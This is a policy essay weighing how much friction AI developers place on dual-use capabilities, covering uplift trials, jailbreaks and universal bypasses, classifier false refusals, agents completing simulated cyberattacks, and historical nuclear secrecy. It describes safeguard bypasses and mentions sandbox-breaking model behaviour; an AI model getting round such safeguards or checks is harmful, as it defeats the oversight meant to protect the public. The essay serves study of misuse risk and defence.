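# How Much Friction to Place on Dangerous AI Capabilities: Weighing Security against Access

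## What friction is and what has to be decided

Companies that release large AI models restrict some of the help those models give because that help can serve both honest work and serious harm. For example, an engineer who looks after a hospital's network reads about a flaw in widely used server software and asks a model whether anyone could exploit it on the version the hospital runs. She needs the answer to decide whether to shut the server down tonight or wait for the weekend. Someone who wants to break into that network would type the same question and need the same answer.

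Help of this kind is *dual-use*, meaning it is useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. A *safeguard* is any measure that makes a model's dangerous help harder to obtain, from refusing to answer to checking the customer's identity. Safeguards seldom make help impossible to get, but they add *friction*, the extra time, money, skill or exposure it takes to get a given kind of help because the safeguard is in place. Someone has to decide how much friction to add, and for whom, before each capable model is released.

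### Why the request alone does not settle it

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives an example similar to the hospital's. A question about the best ways to hack a network may come from a criminal or from a professional looking for weak points to close. Whether the answer does harm depends on context that the developer often lacks. Better reading by the model would not help much, because the sentence about the hospital's server contains no information about who typed it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that attack and defence often draw on the same knowledge and techniques.

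Biology has the same problem. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated actors exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A developer therefore can't rely on users' stated purposes alone. It can also look beyond the single request, for instance by offering *verified access*, which means fewer restrictions for people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

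The person's training matters as well as the purpose. A *novice* has little training in the field where the harm would occur. A *skilled user* has that training, whether the purpose is legitimate or not, so the hospital's engineer and a professional intruder are both skilled users. A model's *uplift* is how much it adds to either kind of user's chance of causing harm, compared with not having the model. An intruder who could have answered the hospital question from public sources in ten minutes gets almost no uplift from a model's answer, while a novice who would never have worked it out may get a great deal. A safeguard can prevent only the harm that comes from uplift, because an attacker can still do everything that was possible without the model.

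Attackers also look for a *bypass*, which is any way of getting the help that a safeguard is meant to withhold. The friction an attacker faces can never exceed the difficulty of the easiest bypass, and one bypass is to use a different model. *Open-weight models* matter here because their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model outside the developer's control. Anderljung and Hazell recall that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter with trivial effort. They add in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their argument, that a developer cannot undo an open release, even if severe harm follows.

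### Two costs

A safeguard is meant to hinder attackers, but it also hinders legitimate users. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no system can guarantee complete prevention of cyber misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". If the model refuses to help the hospital's engineer, who is one of those defensive users, she may leave the server exposed over the weekend. If someone then breaks in, nobody will record that the safeguard contributed.

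Anthropic has described one such choice in unusual detail. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's safeguards to block almost all biology questions. These safeguards use *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests or answers and block those that seem dangerous. When a classifier blocks something, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic expected many *false refusals* (blocked or weakened answers to legitimate requests) and knew they would frustrate biologists. It accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved.

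By August a retrained classifier had cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most of the benefit went to people asking about their lab results or studying for an exam. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained, by Anthropic's account, unusable for professional biology research. Blocks fell further with Fable 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figures of about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1.

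If the burden on attackers held steady over those months, then a developer can reduce the burden on legitimate users through better engineering, without accepting more risk. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The number of blocks is not enough to confirm this, because a laxer classifier would also block less.

### Between blocking everything and blocking nothing

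Anderljung and Hazell call the conflict between the two costs the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, and they express it as the product of two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

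Their product is the harm that a restriction averts divided by the legitimate value it destroys. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage. (The paper's prose inverts the second ratio at one point, but the equation fits the argument.) The "average effect" terms account for restrictions that only partly work. For example, a biologist whose question goes to a weaker model loses some of the answer's value, and an attacker might lose two days finding a bypass.

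To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model receives one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses. A classifier stops 90% of the misuses and 5% of the legitimate uses. The table shows the harm averted minus the value lost, in units where all the legitimate uses together are worth 1.

| | One misuse does as much harm as 1,000 uses do good | As 20,000 uses | As 200,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
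| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the classifier | 0.04 | 1.75 | 17.95 |
| Block everything | −0.90 | 1.00 | 19.00 |

All three columns describe a dangerous model, but the best policy differs between them. In the first, a total block would lose far more benefit than the harm it would prevent. The classifier is only slightly better than blocking nothing there, and if it blocked 10% of legitimate uses instead of 5%, blocking nothing would be better. In the last column, a total block is best because the few misuses that get past the classifier do twice as much harm as all the legitimate uses do good. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it launched Fable 5.

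A ratio above 1 shows that a restriction is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than a narrower restriction. In the middle column, for example, blocking everything scores 2, but the classifier leaves society better off.

Nobody knows the real inputs precisely, so a formal risk model has to estimate them. The counts can also understate both the harm and the benefit of friction. Cutting academics off from the best models weakens outside scrutiny of those models, a loss beyond the blocked answers. Less misuse can also make a technology more valuable to everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in filtering it.

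### When to restrict the capability itself

A safeguard on a model is only one way to intervene against misuse. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into a *Misuse Chain* of three stages, in which someone acquires the capability to do harm, the misuse harms people, and society responds. In the hospital's case, a developer can withhold the model's help at the first stage. The hospital can patch its server and keep good backups so a break-in achieves little. The police can pursue the intruder, who in the United States faces up to ten years in prison for unauthorised access to a network.

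The two authors generally prefer the later stages. By then people know more about what the attacker did with the help, and can act on the misuse while leaving other users alone. A restriction on capabilities comes early, when the developer knows least, and so it tends to be blunt. They consider it most warranted when some or all of these conditions hold:

- the potential harm is very large;
- measures at the later stages would not do enough on their own;
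- the developer can restrict the capability in a targeted way, with little loss to legitimate users.

Chemical weapons easily meet the first two conditions. In 2021 two researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules. Running on an ordinary laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. Limiting the damage of a chemical attack is hard, and punishment comes too late for the victims. Even here, the authors think that controls on synthesis services and precursor chemicals probably matter more than controls on the software. Fraudulent emails tailored to one victim fit the conditions much less well, because they look like ordinary marketing and a filter could hardly catch them without catching marketing too.

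Software vulnerabilities fall somewhere in between. The harm can be grave, but defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws before anyone attacks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes such hardening in a developer's plan against misuse, with the aim that causing severe harm should still require substantial resources and capabilities, even with AI help. Hardening makes attacks more difficult without refusing anyone an answer. Because it takes time and access to capable models, the hospital's engineer has a stronger claim to her answer than a comparison of single requests would suggest.

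The conditions are qualitative. They identify cases where a restriction deserves careful thought, but they don't set a minimum harm or a maximum loss.

### The danger levels that developers declared in 2026

Three years ago, this debate was about image generators and phishing emails. The models of late 2026 pose more serious risks, at least by their developers' own assessments.

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework. In December 2025 it was preparing for models at the High level in cybersecurity, meaning models that can produce working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. By September 2026 it had passed that level with GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places at the Critical level, the first of the company's models to reach it. With suitable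 tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction at each step. OpenAI still released the model broadly, with stronger protections, including stricter limits on dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

In November OpenAI went further with GPT‑6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, only a small group of vetted customers received it at first. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. It says they also developed working exploits with it for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports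 that the model succeeded in 48.5% of cases on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a remote target, which is very nearly the hospital's question. These results are OpenAI's own, although Mozilla's fixes are some independent evidence for the Firefox figure.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB‑1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB‑2 could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB‑1 and short of CB‑2, "with some uncertainty". In June it thought that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors, which is more worrying than the CB‑1 label suggests.

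Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.2, released in November, below CB‑2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) agrees with that decision but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, urges Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments. The request is reasonable because a company that assesses its own model's risk also decides how much friction that risk requires.

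Some evidence suggests that the worry extends beyond laboratory tests. In September, Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). But work that could support a weapon may also be ordinary research.

### Who decides, and in what order

Developers currently make most of these decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes most risk management as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

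Governments can require safeguards, test models before release or forbid the open release of the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, calls on governments to impose security duties on developers, services that host models, organisations that build products with the models, and users. It also calls for equipping defenders quickly, on the grounds that their current advantage may be brief. That claim needs checking because OpenAI sells models to those defenders, though this interest is not a reason to dismiss it.

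Customers make a smaller share of the decision. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to all users, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to approved organisations. An organisation that obtains Mythos has to control who inside it can use the model, and for what.

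The decision-maker first has to decide whom the safeguard should stop, because a measure that defeats a novice may hardly delay a trained team. Earlier controls on dangerous knowledge then give some idea of what a restriction can achieve. The next step is to choose a form of restriction and measure how much friction it adds for attackers and how much it hinders people like the hospital's engineer. Both measurements go out of date as attackers find new bypasses and open-weight models improve, so the decision also requires an estimate of how long the friction will last. The decision-maker needs all of this before setting the level of friction and stating in advance what would justify changing it.

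## Whom to stop: the case for keeping dangerous help out of unskilled hands

A safeguard that only has to stop novices can be much lighter than one that has to stop a trained team. One argument holds that stopping novices is enough. It has four steps:

1. Few people are both able and willing to cause mass harm.
2. A capable model can give the ability to people who have only the will.
3. Skilled people gain less from the model, more often have a legitimate use for it, and are harder to stop.
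4. A safeguard therefore succeeds if causing harm still takes skill, provided that an unskilled person cannot trivially bypass it.

### Ability and will

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the fullest case for the first two steps in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Drawing on an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, he argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and the patience. Amodei suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated, and he fears that a model could break the correlation by giving the loner a virologist's ability.

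The argument holds even without a negative correlation between skill and the will to do harm. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the training to make a biological weapon, and trained and untrained people are equally likely to want to make one. A model that gave everyone the equivalent of that training would multiply the number of people with both the skill and the will by 10,000. No current model comes close to that, but the example shows that the argument depends mainly on how rare the skill is.

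History is consistent with this picture but doesn't prove it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that successful biological attacks are very rare, and quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do seldom also have the expertise and resources. But if few enough people want to attack, making more people able to do so adds little danger. Studies also find that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He answers that only capable people can succeed at a difficult attack, whether or not most people who want to try are capable. That is correct, but it also means that records of successful attackers can't confirm his correlation.

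Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that people may lack the will to carry out a biological attack, since it may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims and takes months of work. He replies that motives change, and that such an attack needs to happen only once. His reply is a good reason for caution, although it includes no estimate of how many people would be willing to carry out an attack.

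The second step has drawn a different complaint, that models only repeat what anyone can find online. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have defended their models' answers this way. But a novice also lacks an essential skill that, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, nobody can get from a textbook alone, which is working out why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one. Amodei worries that a model could supply this skill interactively, as technical support talks a customer through a repair, but over weeks or months. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot's safeguards, told the New York Times that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A novice, who knows even less about what to ask, might gain more from such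 an answer. Still, experts in the same coverage say an attack would take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

Legitimate uses by skilled people are easy to find. The Stanford researcher Brian Hie used an AI system to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, and newer versions may help design proteins against cancer, though they could also produce new toxins. Some scientists warn that tighter limits would slow drug discovery. Skilled people are also harder to stop because they can look elsewhere for an answer, notice when a model is wrong and divide a project into questions that look innocent. Whether they gain less from a model is much less certain, and the trials below bear on that question.

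### Friction against impulse

In *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) defends friction without mentioning skill. He observes that handguns and fentanyl are available around the world, but grocery stores don't sell them next to the snacks. A little distance gives someone with a violent impulse time to stop. He accepts that some models will help with anything, and he wants open models to match the best closed ones. He objects only to making such unrestricted help the default for billions of people.

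Miessler's argument and Amodei's imply different tests for a safeguard. On Amodei's account, a safeguard fails if a novice can find a way around it in an hour, because someone planning a months-long project will spend the hour. For Miessler, the same safeguard may work well, since many impulses pass within an hour. His case is therefore strongest for harms that a person can commit quickly and alone, such as an assault, and weakest for a biological weapon.

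### Letting skilled people in, or failing to keep them out

The last step of the skill argument can support two policies that people often confuse.

A developer can grant the capability to skilled users on purpose, as with the approved customers of Mythos and GPT‑6 Cyber. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a similar plan in Britain, where the government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Google DeepMind is looking to provide trusted access to its most capable Gemini models. Under such a policy, someone checks who the users are and can review what they do and withdraw their access.

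Alternatively, a developer can withhold the capability from everyone and accept that a sufficiently skilled person could bypass the safeguard without anyone checking their purpose. The hospital's network engineer might be able to find a bypass, but she would risk losing her account, and she has a server to deal with tonight. An intruder has more time and fewer scruples, so tolerated bypasses are likely to help attackers more than they help people like her.

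So the needs of scientists and defenders are a reason to give them access deliberately, not to leave safeguards leaky. Tolerating leaks may still be reasonable if they are small and closing them would be very burdensome. Deliberate access has its own weakness, because a credential proves training but is weak evidence of intent.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

If models can replace skill, novices who have them should do better at dangerous work than novices who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory test of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks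 that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use as a research tool. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by about two and a half.

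The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have come out ahead.

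The evidence that models help is clearer for smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models reached the stage. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

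Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements, mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The pooled estimate is consistent with a doubling but makes a tripling unlikely, at least for hands-on tasks like these. The two measurements cover different tasks, so both may be right.

Whether later models will help more depends on why these ones helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on the hands and eyes, in which case better text will not help much. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more useful than any single model. Another explanation is that the models were wrong. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told journalists that they often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by two research organisations, SecureBio and RAND, also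 found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that missing hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. More accurate models would remove the barrier created by incorrect advice.

The trial also probably understates how hard the whole undertaking would be, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. But it may understate how much models can help a more practised user. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial measured uplift but did not test whether safeguards work. Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says that a trial on this scale took four people more than a year.

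### Tasks that need only a computer

Models help novices far more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself slightly more than tripled. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts without them. On most of the tests, models working alone scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have.

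The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found a gain of similar size on a task closer to laboratory work. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A protocol is only written instructions, and the Hong trial shows how far a novice can be from carrying one out.

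Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that safeguards had hindered their participants. Among those with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards, and the researchers conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure is too weak to support that conclusion, because someone who never mentions a safeguard may never have triggered one. The percentages in this part of the paper fit a group of 77, although the paper describes 57 participants, so it is unclear what they count. Some participants had experience testing models, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model with which Anthropic introduced its stricter biological protections. The results show only that in 2025 people without biological training could work on these problems for hours and seldom complain about a safeguard.

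In cybersecurity, the evidence changed within a few months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK institute commissioned RAND to run with attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI models, attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps from start to finish. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a model. On the easiest one, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. The skill argument predicts this pattern, but the gains were generally not statistically significant.

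Half of the participants with models met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The safeguards slowed people down, but the trial did not compare guarded with unguarded models, so it can't show how much uplift the safeguards prevented.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. It solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using models publicly available in April 2026. The researchers gave simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process stalled.

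The exercises had no active defenders, so real networks should be harder. Still, the result undermines the skill argument's assumption that users must carry out the work themselves. Novices often fail to understand and apply a chatbot's advice, but an agent does that work for them. Where a task needs only a computer, the user's lack of skill no longer offers much protection, so the safeguard has to provide most of the friction.

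### Borrowed bypasses and the wrong kind of skill

The argument holds only if an unskilled person can't trivially bypass the safeguard. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a novice can use a bypass that a skilled person has published. Hacking has long worked this way. Sperisen and colleagues recall that "script kiddies" could exploit even known flaws only with code that better programmers had written. In biology, too, testers have used already known techniques to get sensitive answers from chatbots, and one expert compared current protections to a "flimsy wooden fence".

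Amodei replies that casual jailbreakers sometimes believe they have defeated a classifier when they have extracted only one piece of information, such as a virus's genome sequence. That doesn't give a novice the weeks of step-by-step advice that a weapon would require. The serious danger is a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable bypass that works on most harmful requests in a field. The developer of a hosted model, unlike the publisher of an open-weight one, can also block a published bypass after learning about it.

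This is a fair reply for a long biological project on a hosted model. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an agent that needs less than an hour can finish before anyone closes the bypass. In either field, a developer should ask how much skill it takes to use the easiest bypass in circulation, rather than how much it took to discover it.

Getting a model to misbehave also takes different skills from growing a virus, and someone can have one without the other. The experienced model testers among Zhang's participants were novices in biology. A safeguard that only skilled bypassers can defeat might therefore let through a clever amateur with no laboratory training and stop a professor of virology. It would then fail to preserve the need for biological skill, which was its intended purpose.

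The safeguard can still reduce the number of attackers. If few of the people who want to cause harm can bypass it, fewer of them get the help, whatever they know about biology. But this benefit is weaker than the argument implies. It depends on how rare the bypassing skill is and whether an attacker can borrow or buy it, which a developer has to measure separately. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although some took its experts far more effort than others.

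### Attackers who already have training

Trained people have carried out attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, appears to have sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Amodei discusses both cases and argues that such people are rare, which is why their crimes become so famous. He adds that neither Aum Shinrikyo nor Ivins used a contagious agent, because even they could not make or obtain one.

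Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo had trained in virology at Kyoto University and tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. (Amodei calls him the cult's leader, but the leader was Shoko Asahara.) A good model might have helped Endo overcome the remaining obstacles. Many people have some relevant training without being experts, and a safeguard designed around beginners may do little to stop them.

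Ivins is a problem for deliberate access because, as a biodefence researcher, he had the qualifications and employer that a verification scheme would look for. He would probably have passed an identity check, so such a scheme also needs to monitor what its approved users do.

These cases raise a broader doubt about the claim that skilled people gain less, which may be true in relative terms but false in absolute ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.01% to 0.11%, and a trained person's from 5% to 10%. The novice's chance has grown elevenfold while the trained person's has only doubled, but the trained person has gained 5 percentage points and the novice only 0.1. Novices then account for most of the added attacks only if willing novices outnumber willing trained people by more than 50 to 1. If a trained attacker would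 also kill ten times as many people as a novice, novices account for most of the added deaths only if that ratio exceeds 500 to 1.

Nobody knows the true ratio. Amodei's premises suggest that it is high, since he expects trained people to be less likely to want to cause destruction, but he also warns that experts could use models to cause it on a larger scale. The trials don't settle it. Novices gained more percentage points in RAND's easiest exercise, possibly because many technical participants could have completed it without a model. Hong and colleagues tested no experts, but they suggest that experts benefit more from a model in some ways, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. In cybersecurity, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for misuse, and they question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is a good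 guide to the risk they pose.

The skill argument fits a model at Anthropic's CB‑1 threshold, where the main new danger comes from people who previously lacked the skill to make a known weapon. At CB‑2, the threshold for novel weapons, even a well-trained team would gain something it could not otherwise get, so the developer needs a safeguard that stops skilled people as well as novices.

### Attackers who can wait

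Delay seems to deter the wrong people. Someone acting on impulse may give up when a model refuses, but that person would probably have abandoned a months-long weapons project anyway. Anyone who would finish such a project has to be patient. Amodei gives the example of the September 11 hijackers, who put a great deal of time and effort into their attack. Having to spend two days finding a bypass would hardly have discouraged them.

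The strength of this objection depends on the length of the project. The results with Claude Code suggest that some cyberattacks no longer need patience, which brings them within reach of impulsive people. Miessler's argument then applies directly, and even an hour of friction may prevent some attacks. For longer projects, a single delay at the start achieves almost nothing, but repeated obstacles are more useful. A novice who needs advice for weeks has to keep the bypass working all that time, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice the pattern and close the account.

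Delay can also help if defenders use the time. If a safeguard delays an intruder by three days, the hospital's engineer may have patched her server by then. Defenders against biological weapons can rarely use a short delay this way, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A safeguard against biological weapons therefore has to expose a patient attacker to detection or withhold help the attacker needs, since delay alone is not enough.

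## What past controls on dangerous knowledge achieved

Governments restricted dangerous knowledge long before AI models existed. The same four questions apply to each of the six restrictions below: what the government restricted and whom it exempted, what it took to get round the restriction, how long the restriction held, and how much it hindered legitimate work. Evidence on the last question is usually the weakest, because few people record the research that a restriction prevented.

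### Nuclear weapon design

American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information or taken it from official files. People with the right security clearance may see it, but a physicist without one may not publish a design she works out on her own.

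In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, began to test how much protection this secrecy gave. It asked physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from open literature alone, according to newly declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The laboratory named the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with the committee that oversaw them only in writing, so that an expert's reaction could not reveal whether they were on the right track.

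Three physicists took part between 1964 and 1967 and spent about three person-years in total on the design. One of them recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who compiled the final report, told them their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

For people as able as these, secrecy added at most about three person-years to the design work. They ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. Unlike the designers of the first bomb, they also knew that a bomb was possible. Still, three person-years is very little for a government, and the plutonium would have cost it far more. The project's report put the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, with running costs of around $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The National Security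 Archive regards access to such material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons even now.

The government's best-known attempt to enforce the secrecy in court failed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to print the freelance writer Howard Morland's conjectures about how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Warren's federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban lasted six months and nineteen days in all. The government gave up a day after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen that disclosed the key principles, according to a press report of the time, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*.

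The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1996) thinks the lawsuit backfired. In his account, in *Knowing Machines*, it drew attention to Morland's article, in effect confirmed some of Morland's guesses, and made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By the late 1980s, an illustrated coffee-table book discussed hydrogen bomb design.

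### Know-how that documents do not carry

If the design was so easy to work out or find, secrecy can't explain why so few countries have the bomb. The cost of plutonium explains much of this. Another part of the explanation may be *tacit knowledge*, know-how that documents don't convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on such knowledge that they would in a sense be uninvented if one generation of designers failed to train the next.

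Building the atomic bomb at Los Alamos took far more work than expected. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join because putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because practical tasks that were supposed to be simple kept turning into research programmes. Shaping the metal, casting explosives without cracks and timing the detonators all took skills that nobody yet had.

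Countries that copied the bomb had to develop many of these skills themselves. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that Soviet scientists set out to copy it with Stalin's full support and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Much of that time went into making plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how does not explain all of the delay.

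Two other cases better separate the effect of know-how from that of material, though neither does so cleanly. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how Livermore, founded in 1952, had all the written knowledge of Los Alamos and still failed in its first two tests, one of which left the test tower standing. But Livermore was deliberately trying new designs, which would have made failure more likely anyway. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis judges that this help hardly sped up Pakistan's own programme. The Pakistani case is more telling, but it rests on news reports.

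The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this, because its physicists stopped at a paper design, and the skills Los Alamos had to develop were mostly those needed to turn a design into a working object. The barrier is lower for people willing to accept a crude weapon, as a terrorist group might be even if no air force would. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, and they think South Africa's programme partly did so.

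Tacit knowledge also becomes less necessary over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Overall, he judges that missing know-how seldom stops a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

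In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By 1995 Mackenzie and Spinardi counted six countries that had mastered the bomb, and a few others that had come close or held untested weapons. Secrecy was only one reason for this slower spread, along with treaties, alliances and the expense of making plutonium.

Nobody seems to have measured how much the restriction hindered legitimate work. It did hurt Britain, whose scientists had helped at Los Alamos and which Congress cut off from American results in 1946. Most physicists probably lost little, because research on shock waves, explosives and reactors stayed open, but the physicists at Livermore used that same open research to get around the restriction.

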